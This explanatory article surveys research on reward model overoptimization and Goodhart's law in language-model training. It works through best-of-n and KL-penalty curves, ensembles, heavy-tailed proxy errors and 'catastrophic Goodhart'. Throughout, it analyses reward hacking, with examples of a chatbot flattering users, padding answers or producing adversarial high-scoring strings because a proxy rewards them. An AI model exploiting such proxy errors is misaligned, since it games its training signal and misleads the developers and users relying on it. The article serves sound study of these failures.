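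If gold reward runs from 0 to 1 and ε is 0.01, this limit is 0.1 at n = 100. At n = 10,000 it is 1, the whole range, so the proxy's high average accuracy on ordinary answers no longer guarantees anything. A larger n also gives a better chance of drawing a good answer, which works against the loss. Huang and colleagues proved that for some combinations of chatbot and proxy, the loss grows about as fast as the limit allows. The loss in a given case depends on where the proxy's errors are, including how they behave in the extreme tail.

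They tested best-of-n on maths and science questions, where the gold standard was whether the answer was correct. With a 1.4-billion-parameter reward model, accuracy on school maths problems rose and then fell. For one chatbot, Phi-3-Mini, best-of-8,192 ended up 5.6% less accurate than a single answer. With three larger reward models, best-of-8,192 (about 8 nats) was still 4% to 13% more accurate than a single answer on the same problems, and 15% to 42% more accurate on a harder set, though accuracy might have been higher at a smaller n.

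### Limiting how far any answer can be favoured

In best-of-n, the number of answers drawn sets the optimization pressure. Huang and colleagues separate the pressure from the number of answers with a method called inference-time pessimism. The method draws a large set of answers, calculates a cutoff score and rejects any answer below it. It accepts each remaining answer with a probability proportional to how far the answer scores above the cutoff. A separate setting, β, limits how much more probable any answer can become. Drawing more answers then makes the procedure more accurate without increasing the pressure indefinitely.

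This corresponds to penalizing the χ² (chi-squared) divergence instead of KL. KL averages the logarithm of how many times more probable each answer has become, while χ² averages the multiple itself, so χ² grows much faster when the policy concentrates on answers that used to be extremely rare. An earlier method, χPO (2024), used the same kind of penalty when training directly on preferences.

For a given β, the method guarantees a minimum performance that doesn't get worse as n grows. Accuracy can still fall from an earlier peak, but not below that minimum. With the small reward model that had made Phi-3-Mini 5.6% less accurate on school maths, pessimism raised accuracy by 0.9%, although this was within the margin of error. With the strongest reward model on that task, it did no better than best-of-n (12.4% against 13.1%). Pessimism seems to be most useful when the proxy is poor.

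### Do several reward models remove the fall?

Developers can also train several reward models and combine their scores. If one model wrongly gives an answer a high score, the others may not. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, trained groups of five reward models on the same data, changing only the random seed. They compared using the mean score, the lowest score, and the mean minus a penalty for disagreement between the models. The policy had 1.4 billion parameters and the gold model had 7 billion.

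"Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization" also repeats its experiments with 25% of the labels reversed, because human annotators often disagree about that much. With best-of-n, using the ensemble's lowest score or penalizing disagreement among its members prevented any visible fall in gold reward up to n = 12,500, or 8.4 nats, with or without noise. Using the mean score did not prevent a fall when the labels were noisy. The mean can stay high when one member is badly wrong, so the optimizer can still exploit that member's error.

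Ensembles improved the final gold score by up to about 30% without noise and 75% with it, compared with the average for single reward models. Some single-model runs had already passed their peaks by the end of the experiment, so part of the improvement comes from avoiding that decline rather than reaching a higher peak. Because best-of-n stopped at 8.4 nats, the results can't show whether the peak disappeared or moved beyond that point.

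In reinforcement learning, the lowest-score and disagreement methods reduced the fall but did not eliminate it. Adding a small KL penalty of 0.01 was enough to prevent it in these runs, with no notable loss of performance. A single reward model trained on noisy labels needed a penalty 20 times as large, so the policy improved much less.

Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) found less encouraging results with preferences from real people in *Helping or Herding?*. They pretrained five language models with different random seeds, then made five reward models from each. All 25 had similar accuracy on ordinary held-out comparisons. But on two of the tasks, summarization and helpful dialogue, reward models from different pretraining runs picked different answers as the best of 16 more than half the time.

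Reward models from the same pretraining run were more alike, and each tended to overrate the answers that the others chose. Ensembles whose members came from different pretraining runs therefore worked better than those whose members shared one, though both beat a single model. Coste and colleagues had used only ensembles with a shared pretraining run. The finding also suggests that Anthropic's earlier test with two reward models may have understated overoptimization, because the base models for both were pretrained on the same data.

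Even the more diverse ensembles did not stop overoptimization. Eisenstein and colleagues found that optimization amplified errors that every ensemble member shared. Summaries became too short when the reward was for factual accuracy and too long when it was for general quality. Chatbots trained to be helpful overused formulaic answer formats. Randomly reversed labels don't favour any particular style, so the 25% noise test can't reproduce this kind of error. If the human preferences lean towards longer answers, every reward model trained on them can learn the same bias, and penalizing disagreement between the models then won't correct it.

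## Why does true reward rise, flatten and then fall?

True reward rises at first because ordinary answers with higher proxy scores tend to be better. It falls later only if this is no longer true of the answers that stronger optimization selects.

Garrabrant's *Goodhart Taxonomy* (2017) describes four ways a proxy can fail under optimization, and illustrates them with height as a proxy for basketball ability. Manheim and Garrabrant later expanded the list and subdivided some of them. These types of failure imply different curves, and only some can explain a fall in true reward.

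### Noise lowers the curve but doesn't turn it down

Regressional Goodhart comes from noise in the proxy. Height helps in basketball, but Garrabrant gives the best player's height as only 6 feet 3 inches, and a random seven-footer would probably play worse than that player. Selecting for height partly selects for whatever makes people tall without making them good at basketball.

Suppose an answer's proxy score M is its true reward G plus independent noise Z, and both G and Z follow bell curves with an average of zero. Gao and colleagues give the expected true reward of an answer whose proxy score is m:

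E[G | M = m] = m × Var(G) / (Var(G) + Var(Z))

Var is the variance, so true reward and noise contribute to the proxy score in proportion to how much each varies. If the variances are equal, a high proxy score is as likely to come from G as from Z, and each contributes half of it on average.

If both variances are 1, the proxy has a standard deviation of √2, or 1.41. The best of 1,000 draws from a bell curve is on average 3.24 standard deviations above the mean, so best-of-1,000 raises the proxy score by about 4.6. Only half of that, about 2.3, is true reward. At n = 60,000, the proxy gains about 6.0 and true reward about 3.0. True reward is still rising, but a developer who trusted the proxy would expect twice the improvement that users get.

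Noise of this kind cannot make the curve fall. The fraction in the formula is positive however large the noise is, so a higher proxy score always means a higher expected true reward. Even if the noise had 99 times the variance of the true reward, the highest-scoring answer would still be the best choice, although only 1% of the proxy gain would be real. Garrabrant calls regressional Goodhart by far the most benign of the four kinds and the hardest to avoid.

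The bell-curve model does produce some flattening. The bell curve's shift is proportional to d, the square root of KL, so the first nat of KL shifts it by 1.41 standard deviations and the second by only another 0.59. Even with a perfect proxy, true reward would therefore flatten when plotted against KL, although it would rise in a straight line when plotted against d.

All this assumes that extreme noise is very rare. According to *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025), optimization can become useless or harmful when the proxy's error has a heavier tail than the goal.

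### Unusual answers can turn the curve

In extremal Goodhart, optimization reaches unusual cases where the proxy no longer tracks the goal. Height usually helps in basketball, but the tallest person on record, Robert Wadlow, was 8 feet 11 inches and needed leg braces to walk. Gao and colleagues give answer length as an example. They had seen optimized policies write very long answers when people would have preferred short ones.

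Suppose an answer of L words has a quality of L − L²/800 points. Quality rises with length up to 400 words, where it peaks at 200 points, and then falls. The starting chatbot's answers average 200 words, with a standard deviation of 50, so nearly all of them have between 100 and 300 words. Over that range, quality rises from 87.5 to 187.5 points. A reward model trained on these answers could reasonably learn to give half a point per word.

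Raising average length by a given amount takes the fewest nats when the whole bell curve of lengths shifts upwards and keeps its width. The table shows how average length, proxy score and quality change.

| KL (nats) | Average length (words) | Proxy gain | True gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 200 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 300 | 50 | 37.5 |
| 8 | 400 | 100 | 50 |
| 18 | 500 | 150 | 37.5 |
| 32 | 600 | 200 | 0 |
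| 50 | 700 | 250 | −62.5 |

The true gain follows αd − βd², the formula that fitted the best-of-n experiments, with α = 35.4 and β = 6.25. It shifts smoothly from rising to falling because the value of an extra word declines steadily. An extra word adds half a point at 200 words, a quarter of a point at 300 and nothing at 400, and at 500 it lowers quality by a quarter of a point. The proxy was wrong from the start, but between 100 and 300 words a straight line stays within 12.5 points of the true quality.

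Manheim and Garrabrant call this failure model insufficiency, because the proxy is too simple a description of a relationship that stays the same. They distinguish it from a change in regime, where the relationship itself changes past some boundary. For example, an instrument may read too low in winds stronger than it was designed for, so the same reading then corresponds to more damage. In their simplest model, the goal equals M + x up to the boundary and M + y above it. If y is smaller than x, the goal drops by x − y when the proxy M crosses the boundary, then rises again.

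Extremal Goodhart can therefore make true reward turn down smoothly or drop suddenly, depending on how the relationship between proxy and true reward fails. A developer can't tell which to expect just from knowing that a failure is extremal.

### Causes, adversaries and overlapping categories

Causal Goodhart occurs when the proxy and the goal are correlated but raising the proxy doesn't raise the goal. Tall people tend to be better at basketball, but practising basketball won't make anyone taller. Informative answers tend to be long, so a reward model may learn to favour length. A chatbot can then raise its score by padding its answers. If the padding does no harm, true reward stays level while the proxy climbs. Gao and colleagues expected causal Goodhart to look much like regressional Goodhart in their experiments.

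According to *Goodhart Taxonomy*, the causal problem disappears if the optimizer only chooses among cases that arise naturally. Best-of-n chooses only among answers the chatbot already produces, and the long ones it picks tend to be informative. Reinforcement learning, however, can teach the chatbot to pad its answers.

The evidence for such a difference is mixed. When Gao and colleagues plotted gold reward against proxy reward instead of KL, the curves for reinforcement learning and best-of-n looked much more alike. Reinforcement learning at first needed a higher proxy score to reach the same gold reward, as expected if some of the gain came from padding. But its gold reward peaked higher than that of best-of-n.

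In adversarial Goodhart, an agent with different goals knows how someone will use the proxy and exploits it. An aspiring professional basketball player, for instance, might lie about their height. Manheim and Garrabrant describe the agent as working through the other three effects, so adversarial Goodhart has no separate true-reward curve.

The forum post *Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”* objects that regressional Goodhart isn't Goodhart's law, because a noisy measure that is just as informative about the highest scorers as about everyone else is still a good measure. The post also argues that the adversarial category is too broad. Because the taxonomy defines that category by agents and the others mostly by statistics, it is hard to show that the four categories don't overlap or that they cover every case. The post's author had nevertheless come to think that a mixed list was the best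 anyone could realistically do.

Manheim replied that his paper with Garrabrant had already described the adversarial kind as less clear than the others. He added that he had later concluded that failures involving several agents are all single-agent failures, caused by misaligned goals or poor coordination. His reply largely concedes that the kinds overlap, and the original paper also says that they often occur together. The objection to the regressional category is a good one for these curves, because bell-curve noise explains why true reward rises less than expected but not why it starts to fall.

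### What α and β can identify

Gao and colleagues used the taxonomy to interpret their fitted constants. The slope of the proxy score against d is greater than α, and they attributed the difference to regressional Goodhart. They expected β to come mostly from extremal Goodhart.

This reading holds exactly in the length example. The proxy gains 35.4 points per unit of d, which equals α, so there is no regressional gap. β comes entirely from the bend in the quality formula.

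However, other causes can produce the same constants. Suppose people want information and dislike jargon, but the reward model gives higher scores for both. Let the amounts of information (I) and jargon (J) be independent and normally distributed with variance 1. If the true reward is 2I − J and the proxy is 2I + J, each extra proxy point brings an average of 0.6 points of true reward. Independent noise of the right size would give the same average gain, so a low α could come from a systematic bias instead of noise.

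Noise and bias need different remedies, because combining several reward models can't remove a bias toward jargon that they all share. A strong enough bias can also make the curve fall from the start, which noise never does. For example, if the true reward is I − 2J and the proxy is I + 2J, each extra proxy point lowers the true reward by 0.6 points.

In the reinforcement learning formula, d(α − β log d), the split between α and β also depends on the unit used for KL, so α alone can't be a measure of noise. Measuring KL in bits instead of nats makes d about 1.2 times as large, which adds a constant to log d. To describe the same curve, the new α has to include 0.18 times the old β. The best-of-n formula doesn't have this problem, because a change of unit rescales each constant separately.

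The experiments don't separate the mechanisms either. The gold model's labels in the 2022 study contained no random noise, so the proxies' errors came from their limited size and training data. Such errors can look like noise among ordinary answers and like a systematic failure among extreme ones. The regressional gap also depends on the proxy's slope, but a straight line fitted the proxy scores poorly.

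Khalaf and colleagues came closer to adding pure noise when they randomly reversed labels. The reversals made the rise and fall more noticeable, whereas noise that affected only α should have made the initial rise shallower without causing a fall. A likely explanation is that a reward model trained on noisy labels learns a worse rule, which fails on unusual answers. Label noise may therefore affect both constants. Gao and colleagues' interpretation is plausible, but a good fit to the formula is evidence only for the shape of the curve.

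### Leaving out something people value

True reward can fall even when the proxy perfectly measures everything it covers. In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) model a world where people value several attributes but the proxy includes only some of them. The attributes compete for limited resources, so the optimizer can raise those in the proxy by taking resources from those left out.

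Their example is a system that recommends content. Its total value is the sum of four attributes: advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. The model represents limited attention and screen space by capping the sum of the squares of these attributes at 100. The designers include only revenue and engagement in the proxy because diversity and well-being are hard to measure.

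Suppose revenue and engagement start at 1 each, and diversity and well-being at 7 each, for a total value of 16. The system gradually moves resources from the second pair to the first, keeping the attributes within each pair equal. The total peaks at 20, when all four reach 5. Raising revenue and engagement from 5 to 6 then lowers the total by 0.5, and raising them from 6 to 7 lowers it by another 3.5. Revenue and engagement can reach at most 7.07 each, which leaves diversity and well-being at zero and the total at 14.1.

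The total rises at first only because the system starts with too little of what the proxy rewards. If all four attributes had started at 5, optimization would have lowered the total immediately.

The loss in this example is limited, because cutting diversity below zero would free no more resources. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also prove when the loss can be arbitrarily large. They assume that value and resource use vary continuously and increase with every attribute, and that the optimizer eventually gets as close as it can to the highest possible proxy score. Two further conditions matter:

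- For any level of value, the feasible states at least that good form a closed and bounded set. Roughly, changing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or worse than that level.
- At least one omitted attribute has a low enough floor, so the optimizer can keep taking from it.

The proof starts by choosing any level of value, however low. Among the feasible states at or above that level, one has the highest proxy score. From that state, the optimizer can raise the proxy further by slightly reducing an attribute the proxy omits and using the freed resources to increase one it includes. The new state has a higher proxy score than any feasible state at or above the chosen level, so its value must be below that level. An optimizer that keeps raising the proxy will eventually pass the highest score among those states, and from then on the value stays below the chosen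 level.

A proxy that omits something doesn't always cause such a loss. Suppose total value is A + B, limited resources keep A + B to at most 10, and the proxy counts only A. Moving resources from B to A leaves the total at 10 however long it continues. This breaks the first condition, because the optimizer can change the world without limit and without making it worse.

Diminishing returns restore the condition. Suppose the resource limit is the same but total value is −e^(−A) − e^(−B), so that each attribute matters more the scarcer it gets. Total value is −0.01 when A and B are both 5, −1 at A = 10 and B = 0, about −148 at A = 15 and B = −5, and about −22,000 at A = 20 and B = −10. The formula has no threshold. Someone who stopped measuring at A = 10 would see a loss of only 1, but each further unit of A multiplies the loss by about 2.7.

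The theorem describes where optimization ends up but doesn't determine how long the improvement lasts. In the worst case there is no improvement, because an optimizer could destroy a great deal of an omitted attribute for a tiny gain in the proxy. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that designers can do better by revising the proxy during optimization so that it always covers the attributes that currently matter most per unit of resource. This works if the optimizer wastes nothing and doesn't move too far between revisions.

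*Against Proxy Optimization* (Neth, 2026) discusses when maximizing a proxy is harmful. According to Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026), Neth criticized the earlier model for considering only proxies that omit attributes. Their paper, *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, therefore studies proxies that reward every attribute but trade them off differently than people do.

Optimizing such a proxy leads to a state where no attribute can improve without another getting worse. People may still rate some of these states very low, and Cross and colleagues prove that each of those low-rated states can result from optimizing some proxy. For instance, a restaurant's AI system that optimizes for both the number of meals and customers' satisfaction could end up sacrificing satisfaction completely. The proof shows that such proxies exist, but not how likely training is to produce one.

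### Running out of good ways to raise the proxy

*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) explains the fall geometrically. It describes a policy by how often it takes each action in each situation, giving less weight to later steps. Expected reward is a weighted sum of these frequencies, so any reward function corresponds to a direction in the space of frequencies. The frequencies have limits, so the possible policies fill a region of that space with flat sides.

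Suppose a chatbot checks its facts in 70% of its answers and flatters the user in 20%, and that it can change the two habits independently. The proxy gives one point for checking and one for flattery. The true reward gives three points for checking and takes one away for flattery. The fastest way to raise the proxy is to increase both habits equally. This also raises the true reward, from 1.9 points per answer to 2.5 when the chatbot checks every answer and flatters in half of them. After that, only more flattery can raise the proxy, so the true reward falls, reaching 2.0 when the chatbot flatters in every answer.

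In general, if the proxy and the true reward point less than 90 degrees apart, following the proxy raises the true reward until the policy reaches a wall. The policy then has to move along the wall, and this new direction may lower the true reward. The direction changes again at each further wall. The wider the angle between the proxy and the true reward, the more likely one of these turns is to lower the true reward.

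The path of fastest improvement consists of straight segments, so the true reward rises in a straight line until the policy meets the wall, then turns sharply and falls at a steady rate. The true reward doesn't jump at this corner, but it gives no warning because its rise doesn't slow beforehand.

Practical training methods make the turns more gradual. Karwowski and colleagues used two methods that keep some randomness in the policy and reduce it as optimization pressure increases. Every action keeps some probability, so the policy begins to turn before it reaches a wall. A language model also has an enormous number of possible answers, and each one that loses nearly all its probability acts as another wall. Many slight turns could produce a curve as smooth as those in the 2022 experiments, though nobody has shown that this happened there.

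*Goodhart Taxonomy* has a similar example with a curved boundary. Proxy and true reward each follow a bell curve and are correlated, but only points inside a circle are possible. If the correlation is 0.75 and the circle has a radius of 5, selecting for a higher proxy score at first picks points around a line that reaches the edge at a proxy score of 4 and a true reward of 3. Stronger selection can then only move around the edge towards a proxy score of 5, where the true reward is zero, the average for an unselected point. Because points are scattered around the line, some reach the edge earlier than others, so the average true reward changes gradually from rising to falling.

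Karwowski and colleagues ran simulations in small artificial environments, including grids, trees and randomly generated problems, to see how often true reward falls. They made ten proxies for each true reward by mixing it with an unrelated random reward in different proportions, then optimized them at a range of pressures. True reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of 30,400 cases. That figure depends on how they generated the proxies, so it isn't an estimate for real reward models. Falls tended to be larger when the proxy was further from the true reward, and smaller when the agent gave little weight to future rewards. The number of situations in the environment made no clear difference.

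The main measure in these simulations was how far true reward fell between its peak and maximum pressure. A slow decline and a sudden drop of the same size count equally, so the 19.3% doesn't measure how sharply true reward fell. In one of the paper's worked examples, varying the proxy did cause a sharp change. The final policy switched from one corner of the region to another once the angle between the proxy and the true reward passed a critical value. A slightly worse proxy can therefore lead to a very different final policy, even if optimization reaches that policy gradually.

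The geometry also suggests when to stop training. Developers can see the proxy's growth slow at each wall without knowing the true reward. In the chatbot example, the proxy gains 1.41 points per unit of distance before the wall and 1 point after it. Karwowski and colleagues prove that, given an upper limit on the angle between the proxy and the true reward, developers can calculate a rate of proxy growth below which further training is no longer safe. The angle in the example is 63 degrees, which gives a cutoff of 1.26, so training would stop at the wall.

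The rule prevented every fall in the simulations, but it also gave up some true reward, because it stops as soon as any possible true reward within the angle limit could fall, even if the actual one would have kept rising. On average, this lost between 10% and 44% of the true reward, depending on the environment. The guarantee also fails if developers underestimate the angle.

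## When does extreme optimization leave no benefit at all?

Very strong optimization can bring true reward back to its starting level if extreme errors in the proxy are common enough. Independent, normally distributed errors only slow the rise in true reward. Several researchers have modeled the proxy as the true reward plus an error, which some call the discrepancy, and worked out what other kinds of error do as the proxy score climbs without limit.

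### Heavy and light tails

The tail of a distribution covers its extreme values. Human height has a light tail, so two strangers whose heights add up to 14 feet are probably both very tall. Wealth has a heavy tail, so if two strangers have a billion dollars between them, one of them probably owns nearly all of it.

An error X has a heavy tail if e^(sx) × P(X > x) grows without limit as x increases, for every positive s, however small. The chance of a large error then shrinks more slowly than any exponential. For example, the power law P(X > x) = 1/x² has a heavy tail. It gives a 1 in 100 chance of an error above 10 and a 1 in 400 chance of one above 20. For the exponential tail e^(−x), those chances are about 1 in 22,000 and 1 in 485 million. This tail is light, but only just, and a bell curve's tail is much lighter.

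### Three kinds of error, three limits

Suppose half of a chatbot's answers are good, with a true reward of 1, and half are bad, with a true reward of 0. The proxy score is the true reward plus an error that is independent of quality. To reach a proxy score of t, a good answer needs an error of at least t − 1, and a bad one needs at least t. The table shows the share of good answers among those that score at least t. The bell-curve errors have a variance of 1, and the power-law errors have a minimum of 1.

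| Minimum proxy score | Bell curve | Exponential, e^(−x) | Power law, 1/x² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 76% | 73% | 50% |
| 2 | 87% | 73% | 80% |
| 3 | 94% | 73% | 69% |
| 5 | 99% | 73% | 61% |
| 10 | over 99.9% | 73% | 55% |
| 100 | over 99.9% | 73% | 50.5% |

The outcome depends on how much rarer an error becomes when it is one point larger. Under the bell curve, an error above 10 is about 15,000 times rarer than an error above 9, so almost no bad answers reach a score of 10. Under the exponential, each extra point makes an error 2.7 times rarer, which gives a plateau. Under the power law, an error above 10 is only 1.2 times rarer than one above 9, so being good barely helps an answer reach the top.

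El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, proved similar results for true rewards spread evenly between 0 and 1. True reward levelled off with exponential error, but with power-law error it rose, fell sharply and returned to its starting average. Their analysis suggests that even a high correlation between proxy and goal gives little protection from power-law error. With a correlation of 0.99, selecting less than roughly the top 14% can be counterproductive. Selecting the top 1% safely would require a correlation of about 0.99995.

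If the true reward also has a heavy tail, the outcome depends on which tail is heavier. When the true reward has the heavier tail, the highest proxy scores come mostly from real quality.

### A high proxy reward at almost no KL cost

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that a KL penalty can fail to prevent the problem when the proxy reward has a heavy tail. For any target proxy reward and any KL budget above zero, some policy reaches the target within the budget.

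The proof constructs a policy that nearly always behaves like the starting policy but occasionally produces an output with an enormous error. Suppose the error exceeds t with probability 10/t. Each such error adds more than t points to the proxy reward, so together they raise its average by roughly 10 points or more, whatever the value of t.

If these outputs had probability q at the start and have probability p now, and the policy changes nothing else about their relative frequencies, the KL cost is:

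p log(p/q) + (1 − p) log[(1 − p)/(1 − q)]

If t = 1,000, then p is 0.01 and, with a tail of 1/t², q is one in a million. The first term is 0.01 × log 10,000, or 0.092, and the second is −0.010, so the KL divergence is about 0.08 nats. At t = 1,000,000 it falls to 0.00015 nats, while the gain in proxy reward is still at least about 10 points. At t = 100 million, a gain of 1,000 points would require a KL divergence of about 0.0002 nats.

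With an exponential tail, q is e^(−1,000) at t = 1,000. The logarithm of p/q is then about 995, and the KL divergence is about 10 nats. Increasing t to a million leaves the divergence about the same, because p becomes a thousand times smaller while the logarithm becomes about a thousand times larger. Extreme errors are too rare under the initial policy for the optimized policy to produce them with only a small KL divergence.

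True reward hardly changes under the low-KL policy. If it follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ, a KL divergence of K nats can change its average by at most σ√(2K), which is 0.4σ at 0.08 nats and 0.02σ at 0.00015 nats. Kwa and colleagues proved that if true reward has a light tail, its average returns to its starting value as the KL divergence goes to zero.

The result is very different when error and true reward are independent and both have tails lighter than any exponential. The best policy under a KL penalty of strength β multiplies each output's starting probability by a factor proportional to e^(proxy reward/β). Since the proxy is the sum of true reward and error, this factor is the product of e^(true reward/β) and e^(error/β). Because error and true reward are independent, the second factor doesn't affect the distribution of true reward, which is the same as if the developers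 had optimized for true reward directly with the same β.

If true reward and error are independent and normally distributed with variance 1, a KL penalty coefficient β of 0.5 raises the mean of each by 2 points, at a KL divergence of 4 nats. Halving β doubles both gains and raises the divergence to 16 nats. The error here only increases the divergence needed for a given gain in true reward. True reward keeps growing as the penalty weakens, as long as better outputs exist.

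### "Catastrophic" means no better than the start

Kwa and colleagues call the heavy-tailed outcome "catastrophic Goodhart": the policy earns a huge proxy reward but is no more useful than before optimization. The name comes from an earlier forum post, *When Is Goodhart Catastrophic?* (2023), where one reader objected that ending up back at the start isn't very bad. The authors replied that they had meant to echo "catastrophic forgetting", the machine learning term for a model losing an old skill when it learns a new one. They added that independent error can't push true reward below its starting average in their model. Returning to that average would still matter to a company that relied on the optimization to make its chatbot safe.

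The theorem also doesn't show that training would find such a policy. Reinforcement learning has to sample an output before it can reinforce it, and these outputs may be one in a million or rarer at first. Developers checking their logs could also notice a reward thousands of points above normal. Kwa and colleagues think that under an ordinary KL penalty, proxy reward and KL would more likely grow together, and true reward could then grow too. They consider the bad outcome likely if developers hold KL to a fixed target.

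Best-of-n needs much more KL divergence to exploit the loophole, because it makes no output more than n times as probable. The policy at t = 1,000 makes its high-error outputs 10,000 times as probable. Best-of-n could match that only with an n of at least 10,000, which gives a KL divergence of about 8.2 nats. A χ² penalty is also larger for these outputs because it averages the multiple itself rather than its logarithm. They add 0.01 × 10,000 = 100 to the penalty, and the high-error outputs still add 100 at t = 1,000,000. With a heavier tail, such as 1/t^1.5, even the χ² penalty would shrink towards zero.

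Developers could instead cap the reward, which removes the heavy tail. But the cap can introduce a new error when the real stakes are heavy-tailed. Kwa and colleagues give the example of a stock-trading agent, whose reward would not reflect huge gains or losses beyond the cap.

### Do real reward models have heavy tails?

In 2024, Kwa and colleagues tested two open reward models, one with 1.4 billion parameters and the other, Starling 7B-alpha, with 7 billion. Starling's scores for 16,000 answers from the chatbot Llama 7B-chat looked close to a bell curve. So did the smaller model's scores for 30,000 strings of random tokens (the word fragments language models process). An outlier made it unclear whether Starling's scores for random strings also fit a bell curve.

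Random sampling rarely finds extreme cases, so the researchers also ran an automated search for strings that Starling scored highly. The best string scored only 2.24, and its log probability under Llama was about −1,340. A policy that produced this string 1% of the time would have a KL divergence of 0.01 × (log 0.01 + 1,340), or 13.35 nats, and would gain less than 0.03 points of average reward. The same KL divergence is enough to shift a normal distribution by 5.2 standard deviations. The exploit therefore gained very little reward for its KL divergence, although a better search might have found a string with a higher score.

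In *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) similarly report that commonly used open reward models often look roughly light-tailed on ordinary prompts. To study heavy tails, they had to create them by raising a proxy's scores to the sixth, eighth or tenth power while keeping the sign. When they then trained a 1.5-billion-parameter policy with a KL penalty, proxy reward generally kept rising as the policy moved away from its starting point, while a stronger reward model's scores rose and then collapsed.

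Raising scores to a power this way doesn't change their order, so best-of-n would still pick the same answers. Reinforcement learning responds to the size of a reward as well as its rank, so a few enormous scores can dominate training. A heavy tail in the scores can therefore harm reinforcement learning without affecting best-of-n.

Whether extreme best-of-n selection still helps depends on whether the top-ranked answers are actually good. *Whether or Where?* (Gui, Shao and colleagues, 2026) tested this for 13 reward models on five kinds of task with checkable answers. In 59 of the 65 combinations, the top eighth of answers by proxy score were at least as accurate as the average answer. The six exceptions were all in code generation. In one of them, accuracy peaked at n = 2 and fell by 5.9 percentage points by n = 32. In three others, selection reduced accuracy from the start, with losses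 of 7.6 to 17.1 points.

One of those three was a 7-billion-parameter Starling model, the same family and size as the one that had looked light-tailed in 2024. Across all the combinations, the spread of the top scores was no better than guessing at predicting where a limit on n would help. The accuracy of the top-ranked answers and the reward model's general accuracy at ranking answers both predicted it very well. Light-tailed scores are therefore weak evidence that best-of-n is safe, because the spread of scores doesn't show which answers get the largest errors.

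### When errors depend on quality

Kwa and colleagues suspected that the errors behind the 2022 overoptimization curves probably depended on quality too. Gold reward would not have fallen if the errors had been light-tailed and independent of quality, and the reward models they tested looked light-tailed. However, they couldn't rule out heavy tails in OpenAI's reward models.

If a proxy's errors depend on the true reward, they can stop true reward from growing without limit under extreme optimization, even when every error is light-tailed and averages zero. In the paper's example, true reward follows a bell curve with variance 1. The proxy scores an answer perfectly if its true reward is above 1 or below −1, and adds bell-curve noise with a standard deviation of 2 to the rest. Noise never raises the scores of answers with a true reward above 1, so at very high proxy scores, ordinary answers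 with large positive errors vastly outnumber them. Ordinary answers with a true reward near 1 need the smallest errors to score that high, so average true reward levels off at 1, although the paper gives the limit as 0. If the same noise affected every answer, average true reward would grow without limit, so removing the errors on the best answers makes the result of extreme selection worse.

The result is more harmful if errors vary most for bad answers. Gui and colleagues proved that when errors follow a bell curve whose spread depends on true reward, extreme selection moves true reward to the level where the spread is widest. If that is the lowest possible level, best-of-n ends there. In one of their simulations, true reward fell 1.94 standard deviations from its peak by n = 512 and ended below its starting average.

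*Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (2026) gives a formula for roughly when this takes over. Suppose correct answers score higher on average, but wrong answers have more widely spread scores, and both follow bell curves. The best wrong answer catches up with the best correct one at about:

n = exp[(difference in averages)² / (2 × (difference in standard deviations)²)]

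If the averages differ by 1 and the standard deviations by 0.25, this happens at n of about 3,000. If the standard deviations differ by 0.5 instead, it happens at n of about 7.

In *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025) describe four possible outcomes of extreme optimization. With no Goodhart effect, the proxy stays correlated with true reward among the highest scorers, and true reward approaches its maximum. In the benign outcome, the correlation fades to zero but true reward still approaches its maximum. In the weak outcome, true reward stays below some level short of its maximum. In the strong outcome, it falls to its minimum. El-Mhamdi and Hoang had earlier used "strong" for any case where more optimization lowers true reward, so a curve that rises and then returns to its starting level is strong under their definition but weak under the 2025 one.

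Majka and El-Mhamdi found that the outcome is benign when true reward and error follow bell curves and true reward varies more than the error, even if the two are correlated. If the error varies more, optimization can lower true reward from the start. This happens in the earlier example where people want information and dislike jargon. The true reward is I − 2J and the proxy is I + 2J, so the error is 4J, which has a variance of 16, compared with 5 for the true reward.

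Their other case has a heavy-tailed error that tends to be larger when the answer is worse. True reward is never negative, averages 1 and has an exponential tail. For an answer with true reward g, the chance of an error above x (for x of at least 1) is:

exp[−g(x^(b−1) − 1)]

Averaged over all answers, the error has a power-law tail, 1/x^(b−1), so a larger b means a lighter tail. Among answers with errors above x, the average true reward is also 1/x^(b−1). At extreme proxy scores, nearly all of the score is error, so true reward falls towards zero, its minimum. Among answers that score above 100, true reward averages roughly 0.0001 if b = 3 and 0.00000001 if b = 5. A lighter tail therefore makes true reward fall faster, the opposite of what one might expect from the independent case.

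However, that comparison holds the proxy score fixed. With b = 5, only about one answer in 100 million scores above 100, compared with one in 10,000 when b = 3. Selecting the top one in 100 million gives an average true reward of about 0.00000001 in both cases. With milder selection, the lighter tail (b = 5) gives a higher true reward. The top 1% of answers average about 5, compared with about 0.13 when b = 3.

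True reward can also fall without limit. El-Mhamdi and Hoang constructed a case where the proxy's error has zero mean and the same variance at every level of true reward, but a heavier tail when true reward is lower. Selecting harder for the proxy then favours ever worse outcomes. Checking the error's mean and variance at each level of true reward would not reveal the problem.

### The dispute over independence

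Independence was the most criticized assumption in *When Is Goodhart Catastrophic?*. A reviewer on the forum argued that people worry about Goodhart's law because proxies behave differently in unfamiliar situations. Smiling faces usually mean happy people, but not in a world full of lifelike copies of faces. An expert can usually judge a research proposal, but perhaps not one written by a superhuman manipulator. Neither failure looks like random noise added to true quality. Another reader concluded that without independence, the theory could justify practically any outcome.

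The authors agreed that the assumption was strong and probably false in practice, but defended it as a starting point. Sophisticated wording or an optimistic tone, for example, might win approval for a plan without having much to do with whether the plan works. The authors also wanted to show that the benefit of optimization can vanish even when errors are unrelated to quality. They expected similar results under weaker assumptions and suggested that it might be enough for errors to have a light tail at every level of true reward, but the example with perfectly scored excellent answers shows that it isn't.

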